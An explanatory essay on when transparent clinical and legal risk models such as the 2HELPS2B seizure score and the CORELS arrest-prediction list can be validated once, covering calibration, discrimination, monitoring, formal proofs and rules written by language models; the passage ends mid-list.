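# Validating a transparent model once: when its predictions can be used without reviewing each one

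## Transparent models and three ways of checking them

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from a few facts. Many of these models are small enough to print on a card. CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. The doctor adds up the points and reads the risk from a table that runs from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. Courts and lenders also use such scores, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces them back at least to a 1928 model of parole violation.

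A transparent model is one whose whole calculation is open to inspection and simple enough for a person to follow. Points scores and short decision trees are examples. A black-box model is one whose calculation is secret or too complicated to follow. Transparent models appeal to busy hospitals because people who can read the entire rule may need to check it only once, and can then act on its predictions without reviewing each one. But checking can mean several different things, and a hospital may have done one of them thoroughly and another not at all.

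### Published formulas and understandable ones

The definition of a transparent model has two parts, which people often confuse. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) call a model interpretable if people can follow its reasoning, and transparent if outsiders can see its full logic. They want models that are interpretable but not transparent, because a lender's model loses its commercial value once a rival can copy it.

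Suppose a bank's rule refuses every applicant with an income below 5K. Under Zhong and colleagues' method, the bank could tell a 19-year-old that it refused the loan because "income is below 5K and age is 20 or under". Everyone who fits that description is refused, so the explanation is faithful in the paper's sense, but the applicant cannot tell from it that age played no part. This might seem misleading, but they reply that the bank could split its rule into two, one for each age group, without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match one of the rules word for word. Either way, the model is transparent to the bank's staff, who can inspect the rule, but a black box to the applicant, who cannot.

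Conversely, a formula can be public but so complex that hardly anyone can use it. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) fitted one such model as a comparison, a regression with 21 variables and fractional weights. Printing its coefficients would let a computer reproduce every prediction, but no doctor would work one out at the bedside. A neural network with millions of published weights would be even harder to work through. A model is transparent in the fuller sense only if people can both get its formula and work through it.

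### The 2HELPS2B score

The simple model from the same study is a good example. Roughly 30% of critically ill patients have seizures, and more than half of those seizures show no clear outward sign, according to *Seizure Assessment and Forecasting With Efficient Rapid-EEG* (2024). Detecting these seizures requires an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous recording is expensive and hospitals cannot offer it to everyone, so doctors need a way to choose which patients to keep monitoring.

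Struck and colleagues built the score from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, searched for the best combination of at most six items, each worth a small whole number of points. The resulting score's name, 2HELPS2B, is a mnemonic for its items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern with a frequency above **2 H**z | 1 |
| Sporadic **e**pileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
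| **L**ateralized periodic discharges, or either of two related patterns | 1 |
| "**P**lus" features: fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| A prior **s**eizure, recent or long ago | 1 |
| **B**rief rhythmic discharges | **2** |

The published risks are 5% for a total of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and more than 95% for 6 or 7. Ustun and Rudin, who describe the algorithm, convert points into risk with the logistic function, and the published figures are what that function gives with a constant of −3:

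risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

At a score of 3, the exponent is zero and the risk is 50%. At a score of 2, the risk is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 26.9%.

In a worked example from *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), a patient with a brain haemorrhage has had an episode of arm twitching, and the first hour of EEG shows periodic discharges over one side of the brain. The twitching counts as a prior seizure and earns one point, and the discharges earn another. The total of 2 gives a predicted seizure risk of 27%. If brief rhythmic discharges appeared later in the recording, the total would rise to 4 and the risk to 73%. The paper recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for a score of 2 or more, 12 hours for a score of 1, and nothing beyond the first hour for a score of 0.

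### Three ways for the 27% to be wrong

Verification means checking that the model and its software compute what they are specified to compute. For this score it is a small job, since six yes-or-no items allow only 64 combinations, but it is still worth doing. The item list on Vera Health's *2HELPS2B Score* page shows one point for brief rhythmic discharges, where the original paper gives two. If the calculator adds up the points it displays, it gives a patient with only that finding a predicted risk of 12% instead of 27%, and recommends 12 hours of monitoring instead of 24.

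Verification also needs a settled specification. The 2017 paper gives the frequency point for any periodic or rhythmic pattern above 2 Hz. The 2020 paper excludes generalized rhythmic delta activity and describes this as the original practice. Two programmers could each follow a published version exactly and produce scores that differ by a point.

The sum may be right and the risk still wrong, if patients with a score of 2 do not have seizures 27% of the time. Validation measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes in a stated population. It requires a record of what happened to patients, so nobody can do it just by reading the card, however short the card is.

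The 27% may be accurate for such patients in general but a poor guide to this one. In output review, a person checks an individual prediction before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may know something that the card has no row for. For instance, Struck and colleagues excluded patients whose EEG was meant to judge their prognosis after cardiac arrest, and they warn that some patients with patterns on the border of a seizure need longer monitoring or a trial of treatment regardless of the time elapsed. A reviewer can catch both kinds of case.

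A specialist has to read the EEG to supply the inputs for 2HELPS2B, but that is not a review of its output. Reviewing the output means looking at the predicted risk, such as 27%, and considering whether to rely on it. In 2017 the developers offered the score as an aid to clinical judgment, so a doctor still makes the decision. With the 2020 flow chart, doctors come closer to acting on the score directly, because continuous EEG is considered unnecessary if the score is 0 after one hour. About 3.1% of such patients had a seizure within the next 72 hours.

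### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A validation study usually reports both how well a model ranks patients by risk and how accurately it estimates that risk, because a model can do one well and the other badly.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. For example, in a group of five patients, two have seizures, with scores of 3 and 1, and three do not, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. They make six pairs of one patient with a seizure and one without. The patient with the seizure has the higher score in five of the pairs, all but the 1 against the 2. The c-statistic is the share of pairs ranked correctly, here 5/6 or about 0.83 (ties usually count as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers call the c-statistic the area under the curve, or AUC.

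Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. The model predicts that 27 of every 100 patients with a score of 2 will have seizures, and it is well calibrated at that score if about 27 do. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but would not change the c-statistic.

A model can also look well calibrated while being useless. Ustun and Rudin give an example from bank marketing, where a crude rounding method removed every item from a score. The resulting model predicted an 11.9% chance of success for every customer. The true rate was 11.3%, so the calibration error on the data used to build the model was 0.6%, the lowest of all the methods they compared. But its c-statistic was 0.5, which means it ranked customers no better than chance.

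The observed-to-expected ratio is the simplest summary of calibration: the events that occurred, divided by the events that the model predicted. Below 1, the model overestimates risk. The 2017 data allow a rough calculation. Multiplying the number of recordings at each score by the predicted risk gives about 736 expected seizures, against 719 observed, a ratio of 0.98. (The counts in the paper's calibration plot add up to 5,742 recordings, where the text has 5,427. The reported seizure rate of 12.5% fits the larger number.)

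That ratio looks excellent, but only because two errors cancel. At a score of 0, the model predicted 148 seizures and about 90 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio near 0.6. At a score of 2, it predicted 175 and about 220 occurred, a ratio of 1.26. A ratio for the whole cohort should therefore never be reported alone. Struck and colleagues instead report an average gap of 2.7% between predicted and observed risk across the scores, with a c-statistic of 0.819. They obtained both by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts, fitting the model on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this until each part had been the test set. Each fitted model was therefore tested on patients who weren't used to fit it, but who came from the same three hospitals.

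The 2020 study was the harder test because it covered 2,111 other patients at six centres, five of which had not contributed to the original data.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |
| Seizures observed, 2017 data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| Seizures observed, 2020 data | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% (5 or more) | |

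The c-statistic was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%. This was within the investigators' preset limit of 5%, but the confidence interval ran from 2.8% to 6.2%, so the true error could exceed the limit. The model slightly underestimated the risk of seizures at scores from 1 to 5. It is impressive that the risk for most scores changed by only a few percentage points, even though 22.3% of these patients had seizures, compared with 12.5% in the first study. The new hospitals had more high-risk patients, and the score largely identified them.

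Later studies tested the score in other settings. Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, found a c-statistic of 0.81 in 1,528 people with head injuries or bleeding in or around the brain. The 2024 rapid-EEG study found 0.85 in 240 one-hour recordings made with quick-to-apply equipment. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score at a hospital in Taiwan on routine recordings, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. They found a c-statistic of 0.881 for seizures in the following 24 hours, and none of their patients with a score of 0 had a seizure in that time.

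The Taiwanese hospital had no continuous EEG, and most of the seizures it recorded were convulsive, so it could easily have missed silent ones. That last result therefore shouldn't be read as an improvement on the 3% or 4% in the table. The hospital used the same card, but the recording and the outcome were different. Validation has to name its population for this reason, and it should also name the kind of measurement and the event that the model predicts. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the US Senate, Rudin warns that models "recycled" from one purpose to another may perform less well. The statement also credits 2HELPS2B's place in critical care entirely to people being able to understand it.

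### After the model goes into use

A fourth activity, monitoring, begins only once a hospital is using the model. It means checking inputs, predictions and outcomes in aggregate. Suppose that 200 patients have a score of 1 over three months, and the model predicts 24 seizures among them. If 26 occur, there is no cause for concern. If 40 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.67 and someone should find out why. Monitoring takes much less work than output review because no one has to look at individual predictions, but it would reveal this problem too late to help those 40 patients.

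2HELPS2B is a locked model, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately changes it. The card still needs monitoring because the patients and recordings can change. Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which a model was built or validated and the data on which it is used. Moving from recordings of six hours or more to recordings of twenty minutes is a clear example.

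When monitoring finds a problem, there are two main repairs. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to current outcomes and keeps most of the model's structure. For 2HELPS2B, one could change the constant in the formula from −3 to about −2.66, without changing any items or points. This would raise the risk at a score of 2 from 27% to the 34% seen in both studies, but it would also raise the risk at a score of 0 from 5% to between 6% and 7%, the wrong direction for that group. Retraining fits the model again on new data, and any part of it may change. Refitting can produce a different card even from the old data. When Ustun and Rudin ran the algorithm again on the seizure recordings with a limit of four items and some further restrictions, they got a score that requires the reader to look for only three EEG patterns, with a c-statistic of 0.801.

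A hospital that wants to act on a score of 2 without reviewing it therefore has to know which of these checks it can do once, and which stop being valid when its patients, practice, software or model change.

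## The argument for validating a transparent model once

The case for checking a transparent model only once has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is a fixed function, so the same inputs always give the same output.
2. People can inspect the whole function.
3. Inspection and testing show that the function is sound.
4. A sound function that does not change stays sound.
5. Reviewing each output therefore adds nothing.

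This is a reconstruction. None of the authors discussed below defends all five steps, and some of them reject the conclusion.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the function, so anyone can confirm them by reading the 2HELPS2B card. Premise 3 is about both the function and the world, because it combines inspecting what the card computes with testing its predictions against what happened to real patients. Premise 4 also appears to be about the function, but that depends on what "sound" means.

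If "sound" means that the card computes what its designers specified, premise 4 is true almost by definition, because the card's arithmetic does not change. But then the conclusion does not follow, because a correct sum can still give the wrong risk. If "sound" means that the predicted risks match what happens to patients, premise 4 is a prediction that future patients will resemble the ones in the test, which may be false.

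The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list. Reviewing each prediction adds nothing only if reviewers know nothing useful beyond the model's inputs, or if their corrections would do as much harm as good.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known defence of models that people can inspect. Many developers keep a black box and add a second model to explain it, but Rudin would rather have one model that people can read. She argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten.

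Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists):

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
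- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. CORELS finds the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The algorithm solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, with a proof that no other list does better on this measure. The proof covers only the records used to build the list. If the county's police began to make fewer arrests for minor offences, the list would still be optimal for the old records but would predict too many arrests among new defendants.

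A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make a typing error. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. Assuming 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%, compared with 3% for three entries. Checking the rules once doesn't prevent these errors, so at the same error rate about 3% of the short forms in each new batch will still contain one.

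Rudin mainly proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would determine which model a court buys but not how often anyone checks it, and she does not claim that one validation is enough. One of her reasons for the proposal counts against the conclusion in step 5. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves, though many may not know that they need to. With a transparent model, they could see the omission and adjust for it. So she values transparency partly because it helps people review individual predictions.

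Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, come closer to the conclusion. They say a system's decisions do not need explanations if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real applications so well that they trust its decisions, even if it is imperfect. The second condition resembles premise 3, but it does not require anyone to be able to read the model. Meeting it also removes only the need for explanations, so a hospital could still have a doctor compare each prediction with the patient.

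### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, connect good evidence that a model is reliable with the decision to stop checking it by treating trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They count discussing a single output with colleagues as monitoring, so the term covers reviews of individual outputs as well as aggregate checks.

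On this account, trust is justified if the person has good grounds for believing the system is reliable, and warranted if the system's reliability causes that belief. Ferrario and Loi describe a doctor who has used a system many times, learned its error patterns and stopped checking it. This doctor's trust may be both justified and warranted. A second doctor, an enthusiast, also stops checking, but only because colleagues praised the system or because its screens are easy to use, which are not good grounds. A third doctor believes the system is useful but checks it anyway, and a fourth started the job a few days ago and has no reason yet to rely on it.

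Ferrario and Loi conclude that being able to understand a model does not give its user a good reason to check it less. Tests of accuracy measure reliability directly, and their results are the same whether or not anyone understands the model. Doctors who use an explanation to examine a doubtful output are monitoring the model more. Ferrario and Loi therefore think it is a mistake to check an explainable model less because it is explainable, if it has passed tests only on limited data and an unexplainable one has succeeded in many more and more varied cases. On this view, premise 2 adds no support to the five-step argument, because a c-statistic of 0.80 is equally good evidence of reliability whether or not the doctor can follow the sum.

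Ferrario and Loi do think that explanations could increase the public's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience. An explanation then shows that the pixels that most influenced the system's output lie far from the lesion, and the dermatologist keeps the original diagnosis. If explanations let doctors catch errors like this, patients have a reason to trust the pair. But this benefit depends on the dermatologist still reviewing outputs, and Ferrario and Loi call for experiments to find out whether explanations make such pairs more reliable.

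In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because trust assumes something about the other party's motives. A points score has no motives, so it cannot betray a patient even when it fails them. The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* drew on both sides. It defined trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, but also agreed that whoever trusts becomes vulnerable to betrayal.

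Hatherley may well be right about the word "trust", but replacing it with "reliance" doesn't change the hospital's problem. The hospital still has to decide whether its evidence is good enough to stop checking each prediction. The distinction matters more to patients, who may think they are trusting a doctor's judgment when they are relying on a card whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

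### Code that a language model writes once

In 2026, several groups of engineers applied similar reasoning to software. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so it fails premise 1. The engineers therefore have the model write an ordinary program, which is a fixed function. They check the program, then run it as often as needed without the model.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, most of them at the company XY.AI Labs, describe such a system for office work in healthcare and other industries. A user writes a specification of the task. The model then writes short functions of 20 to 50 lines, which slot into templates that engineers have already tested. The finished program must pass four stages:

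- a scan for security flaws
- a check of syntax and data types
- a trial run in an isolated environment
- a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers

If it fails a stage, the model writes the code again with the error messages in view.

In the main test, the system had to turn each of 400 written requests into the right call to a piece of software. It produced correct programs for 384 of them (96%), and the last stage caught the 16 failures before deployment. The finished programs gave the same output every time, whereas asking the model directly was reproducible only 95% of the time. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, and asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request, so a program costs less overall after about 17 uses.

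This is good evidence for premise 1, but it supports the other premises less well. The generated code had an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people, so people can inspect the code but will find it harder to follow. The security scan missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable samples, so code that passes it once may still be vulnerable.

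That first test was also the only one in which the programs worked without the model. On 5,680 invoices, a program with no model calls extracted only 20.3% of the key fields correctly. The version that called the model whenever it had to extract information reached 80.0%, the same as asking the model directly.

Trooskens and colleagues give a medical example of this mixed design, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. The fixed rule approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient's body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and required earlier treatments have failed. The rule is transparent, but the model supplies the facts by reading each patient's notes, and the specification requires only that the BMI be between 10 and 100. Suppose the model records a BMI of 27 as 31 for a patient without diabetes whose earlier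 treatments have failed. The number passes the check, and the rule is applied correctly but approves a patient who does not qualify. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checks on the form of the data cannot catch such errors, and they did not measure how the errors develop over long use.

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes a method that keeps the model further from the data. In its example, a user has a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife and wants to know which five species caused the most expensive damage. The model receives a description of the table, with column names, types, ranges and a few sample values, and writes a short program. The user reads the program, approves it and stores it. When next year's file arrives, the software checks that it has the two columns the program needs, then runs the program again without the model.

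The check stops the program from running if someone has renamed a column, but it passes if the costs are now in thousands of dollars, and every total is then wrong by a factor of a thousand. Pawlak and colleagues point out this weakness, but elsewhere they write that once a user has validated the program, any error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. The change of units is a counterexample, because the program still does exactly what the user approved. Premise 4 has failed, since the function's answers are no longer right even though nobody changed it.

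*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) studies a related way of dividing work between code and a language model at Eight Sleep, a sleep-technology company. Fixed code compares a user's night with earlier ones, chooses which measurement to mention, and decides which explanations the logged evidence supports. A language model then writes the message. The model is still needed every night, unlike in a system where a model writes code once and the code then runs without it. Cheng and colleagues also do not say that a model wrote the code.

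The system was tested on 280 nights from 20 users, with six language models. On average, 0.7% of the numbers in the messages were wrong or unsupported. That figure rose to 16.9% when a language model made the comparisons instead of the code. When a language model chose the measurement, it broke the selection rule in 65.8% of cases, whereas the full system with fixed code never did.

That last result is to be expected, because the application's own code contains the selection rule. It doesn't establish whether the rule picks the measurement that matters most for a user's health. Cheng and colleagues say they tested fidelity to a reference system, "not clinical optimality". They did verification, and validation would need evidence about the users' health.

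The same distinction explains why checking once suits some of this software better than it suits a clinical score. The four stages that Trooskens and colleagues call validation mostly compare a program with its specification. For a task such as calling the right function, meeting the specification is almost all that correctness requires. But no specification can determine how many patients with a seizure score of 2 will have seizures.

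### The parity objection

A hospital can also use a locked neural network, which is a fixed function too. If testing shows that it is sound, and sound fixed functions stay sound, then reviewing its outputs adds nothing either. This argument no longer uses premise 2. Anyone who accepts the conclusion for a card but rejects it for an equally well-tested network has to explain what difference reading the card makes.

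Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes in medicine on these grounds. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may believe its results if they have good evidence that it is reliable, and the theory lists four kinds of evidence:

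- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact of its simplifications
- a record of past successes and failures
- expert judgment

Nobody has to understand the calculation to collect any of these. Alex John London makes a similar case from the history of medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, tests can justify using an algorithm that nobody understands.

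Durán and Jongsma's second argument against transparency is weaker. They say that making a black box transparent requires another algorithm to interpret it, and that this algorithm is also opaque, so the problem recurs. The argument holds for software that explains other software, but not for 2HELPS2B or the CORELS list, which people read directly.

The parity objection is much harder to answer, but it does not show that hospitals may use black boxes without review, and Durán and Jongsma do not think it does. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors should not follow even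 a reliable system "blindly", and in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) they add that physicians should at least be able to judge whether its outputs are reasonable.

Their theory does not support a single check either, because a record of successes and failures builds up only through use. Reliability also depends on the place, and they cite Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, as more reliable in one hospital than in another. The objection therefore applies equally to cards and networks, and neither can be validated once and for all.

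### What inspection adds to testing

Defenders of transparent models can reply that inspection reveals things a test sample cannot, for example how a model handles rare inputs. If a combination of findings occurs in one patient in 5,000, a test on 2,000 patients has about a 67% chance of including no such patient ((1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.67). Someone reading the 2HELPS2B card can still work out the score for that combination and consider whether it makes sense. Testers could feed the same combination to a black box if they thought of it, but with 130 inputs there are too many combinations to try them all.

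Inspection can also reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines, instead of the medical content. Test images from the same hospitals would carry the same word, so the network could score well on them and then do badly with new equipment. In an interpretable model, a row marked "portable" would have given a radiologist the chance to object. Rudin argues that nobody could have overlooked the problem in such a model, but that is too confident, because people do miss flaws in models they can read.

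Her experience with New York's electrical grid is better evidence, because reading the models changed the result. Her team predicted failures from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant improvements came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and then processing the data again. The team did this repeatedly, so the project supports inspecting models but not inspecting them only once.

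Reading a model can't always show whether it captures a real biological mechanism. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, distinguish capturing a mechanism from being interpretable, and point out that people can interpret a simple regression on spurious predictors even though it captures no such mechanism. Their example is the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that doctors use to assess the risk of dangerous rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root.

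At 100 beats a minute, the time between beats is 0.6 seconds. A QT interval of 360 milliseconds is then corrected to 465 by Bazett's formula and 427 by Fridericia's. A common upper limit for men is 450, so the same man has a prolonged interval by one formula and a normal one by the other. Any medical student can read both formulas and see where they will disagree, but finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring hearts. Mangalam and Kiyono add that many clinicians do not know which formula their machine uses and accept the number it gives, so they may never inspect the formula even though they could.

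Inspection therefore strengthens premise 3, which is a fair answer to part of the parity objection. If a card and a network have done equally well on the same test, and experts have also read the card and found nothing wrong, the card deserves somewhat more confidence than the network.

Transparency helps less with premise 4, although it does show people which changes to look out for. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it depends on age, sex and prior offences. If the county changes how it records prior offences, the list needs checking again, but a change in how it records employment doesn't affect the list's inputs. Users of a secret model with 130 factors would have to worry about both changes. However, a change in how often the police make arrests would also spoil the list's predictions, and nobody could learn of that change by reading the list.

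## What can be settled by inspecting the model

Some claims about a model cover every input it could receive, such as "no patient gets a predicted risk above 95%" or "a further prior offence never turns a predicted arrest into no arrest". Testing the model on individual cases can refute such a claim but cannot prove it. Whether the claim is true depends only on the model's function, so one proof is enough until somebody changes the function.

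Four kinds of claim are worth proving before a hospital or court uses a model:

- the output always stays within a stated range
- an input always pushes the prediction in the same direction
- a forbidden variable, such as race, has no effect on the output
- no two rules give incompatible answers for the same person

These proofs can establish less than they seem to. A lender can prove that its score does not use race, but if the score uses postcodes and people of different races live in different areas, the refusals may still fall mostly on one group.

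### Listing every combination

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and check the results. The 2HELPS2B card has 64 possible combinations, and each extra yes-or-no item doubles the number. Thirty items give about a billion combinations, which a computer can check, but 130 items give about 1.4 × 10^39, which would take about 4 × 10^22 years at a billion combinations a second.

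Every case can be listed for a small model, even one with numerical inputs such as age. A rule divides ages only at its thresholds, so all ages between two neighbouring thresholds are treated the same. The CORELS list for predicting arrests uses three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences, so 18 cases cover every adult defendant.

| Defendant | 0 or 1 prior offences | 2 or 3 | More than 3 |
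|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Woman aged 18 to 20 | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Anyone aged 21 to 23 | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Anyone aged 24 or over | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |

The table proves that more prior offences never turn a predicted arrest into no arrest, but that being older can change the prediction either way. For a woman with two prior offences, the list predicts no arrest at 20, an arrest at 21 and no arrest again at 24. This is hard to notice in the rules because it comes from combining the first rule, which covers only men, with the second. A court could reasonably ask for evidence that women become riskier at 21.

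### Reading curves and fixing their direction

A model with 130 inputs can still be easy to check if its output is the sum of each input's contribution. In a points score, the highest possible total is the sum of all the positive points, and the sign of an item's points shows whether it raises or lowers the total. A reader can confirm both without listing combinations of inputs.

An additive model works in the same way but gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

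ln(risk / (1 − risk)) = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

Suppose the constant is −3, the age curve runs from 0 to 1.5 and the blood pressure curve from −0.5 to 1. The sum then lies between −3.5 and −0.5, so no patient can have a predicted risk below 2.9% or above 37.8%. If the age curve never falls, a higher age never lowers the predicted risk. A variable with no curve has no effect on the prediction. These properties are harder to check when a model has interactions, which are terms that depend on two inputs together, because whether raising one input raises or lowers the predicted risk can then depend on the value of the other.

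Developers can also fix the direction in advance. A model is monotonic in age if its predicted risk never falls as age rises and everything else stays the same. For a points score, the fitting algorithm excludes negative points for age. For a curve, it can merge neighbouring bands that are in the wrong order. If the death rates in four equally large age bands are 4%, 9%, 7% and 12%, merging the middle two gives 4%, 8%, 8% and 12%. For a decision tree, the algorithm can reject any split that would break the order. The sum of several monotonic trees is also monotonic.

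The constraint guarantees that the predicted risk never falls as age increases, but the true risk may not follow that pattern. If the third age group really has a lower risk than the second, perhaps because a screening programme starts at that age, the constraint has hidden a real effect.

### Automated proof for trees

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "over 65, with blood oxygen below 90%". A program can prove that the tree never predicts low risk for a patient with blood oxygen below 85% by checking the prediction at every leaf such a patient could reach. A tree with 5,000 leaves requires at most 5,000 checks.

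An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so checking each tree separately is not enough. Suppose one tree adds 0.4 for patients of 65 or over and 0.1 for everyone else, while another adds 0.3 for patients under 50 and 0.1 for everyone else. The two highest values add up to 0.7, but the true maximum is 0.5, because nobody is both under 50 and 65 or over. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of leaves, most of which no patient could match.

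A program called a solver can deal with this in four steps:

1. The developer writes the trees as logical constraints. A patient reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and all those leaves must agree about the patient's age, oxygen level and other inputs.
2. The developer adds the opposite of the claim, for instance that a patient has oxygen below 85% and a predicted risk under 5%.
3. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, ruling out large groups of combinations at once.
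4. If it finds some, they describe a patient who breaks the claim. If it proves that there are none, the claim holds for every patient.

The search can take impractically long for a large ensemble, but when it finishes, its answer is a proof. Claims can be proved this way about an ensemble of 100 trees, which is a black box, so a model doesn't have to be transparent for us to prove things about it. Someone does have to think of the claim first, so reading a model is most useful for finding effects that nobody would have thought to test.

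### The asthma term

The standard example is a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the pattern in the data was real, because pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Researchers noticed the effect before anyone used the model. If a hospital had relied on it to decide who needed intensive care, it could have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

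In an additive model, asthma has its own term, so a doctor can edit that term without changing the others. Suppose a patient without asthma has a 10% risk of death and the asthma term is −0.5. The same patient with asthma would have a risk of 6.3%. Setting the term to zero raises that risk to 10%, and setting it to +0.3 raises the risk to 13%. Fitting a logistic regression with negative values forbidden for this term would also give zero, because zero is the permitted value closest to the best-fitting one.

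But neither zero nor +0.3 comes from the data. The patients with asthma in the records were treated in intensive care, so the records can't show how they would have fared without it. The edit may also be incomplete, because part of the effect can remain in related inputs such as wheezing or earlier lung disease.

Editing the asthma term would probably make the model look worse in a validation study. As long as patients with asthma keep going to intensive care, their death rate stays low and the original term predicts it better. The original model is accurate for forecasting deaths under current care but dangerous for deciding who gets that care. A doctor who reads the term can see that it suits the first use but not the second, which an accuracy test would not show.

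### Reviewing rules that a language model wrote

Reading the rules also helps when a language model wrote them. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) had three language models from 2024 translate the criteria for four mood disorders in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, into short logic programs. A typical rule might diagnose a disorder if the patient has at least one core symptom and at least two symptoms in total, and has had a certain condition in the past.

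The programs did badly on 30 invented patients. GPT-4o's was right for 22, the same number as when GPT-4o diagnosed the patients directly. Llama 3.2's was right for nine, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's for eight, with four more partly right. Reading the code explained why:

- GPT-4o's final rules used only the patient's history and ignored current symptoms. It had also defined one type of episode in terms of two others in a way that made the definition circular.
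- Gemini's rules used only current symptoms and ignored history. They gave four patients both bipolar I and bipolar II, which the manual treats as mutually exclusive.
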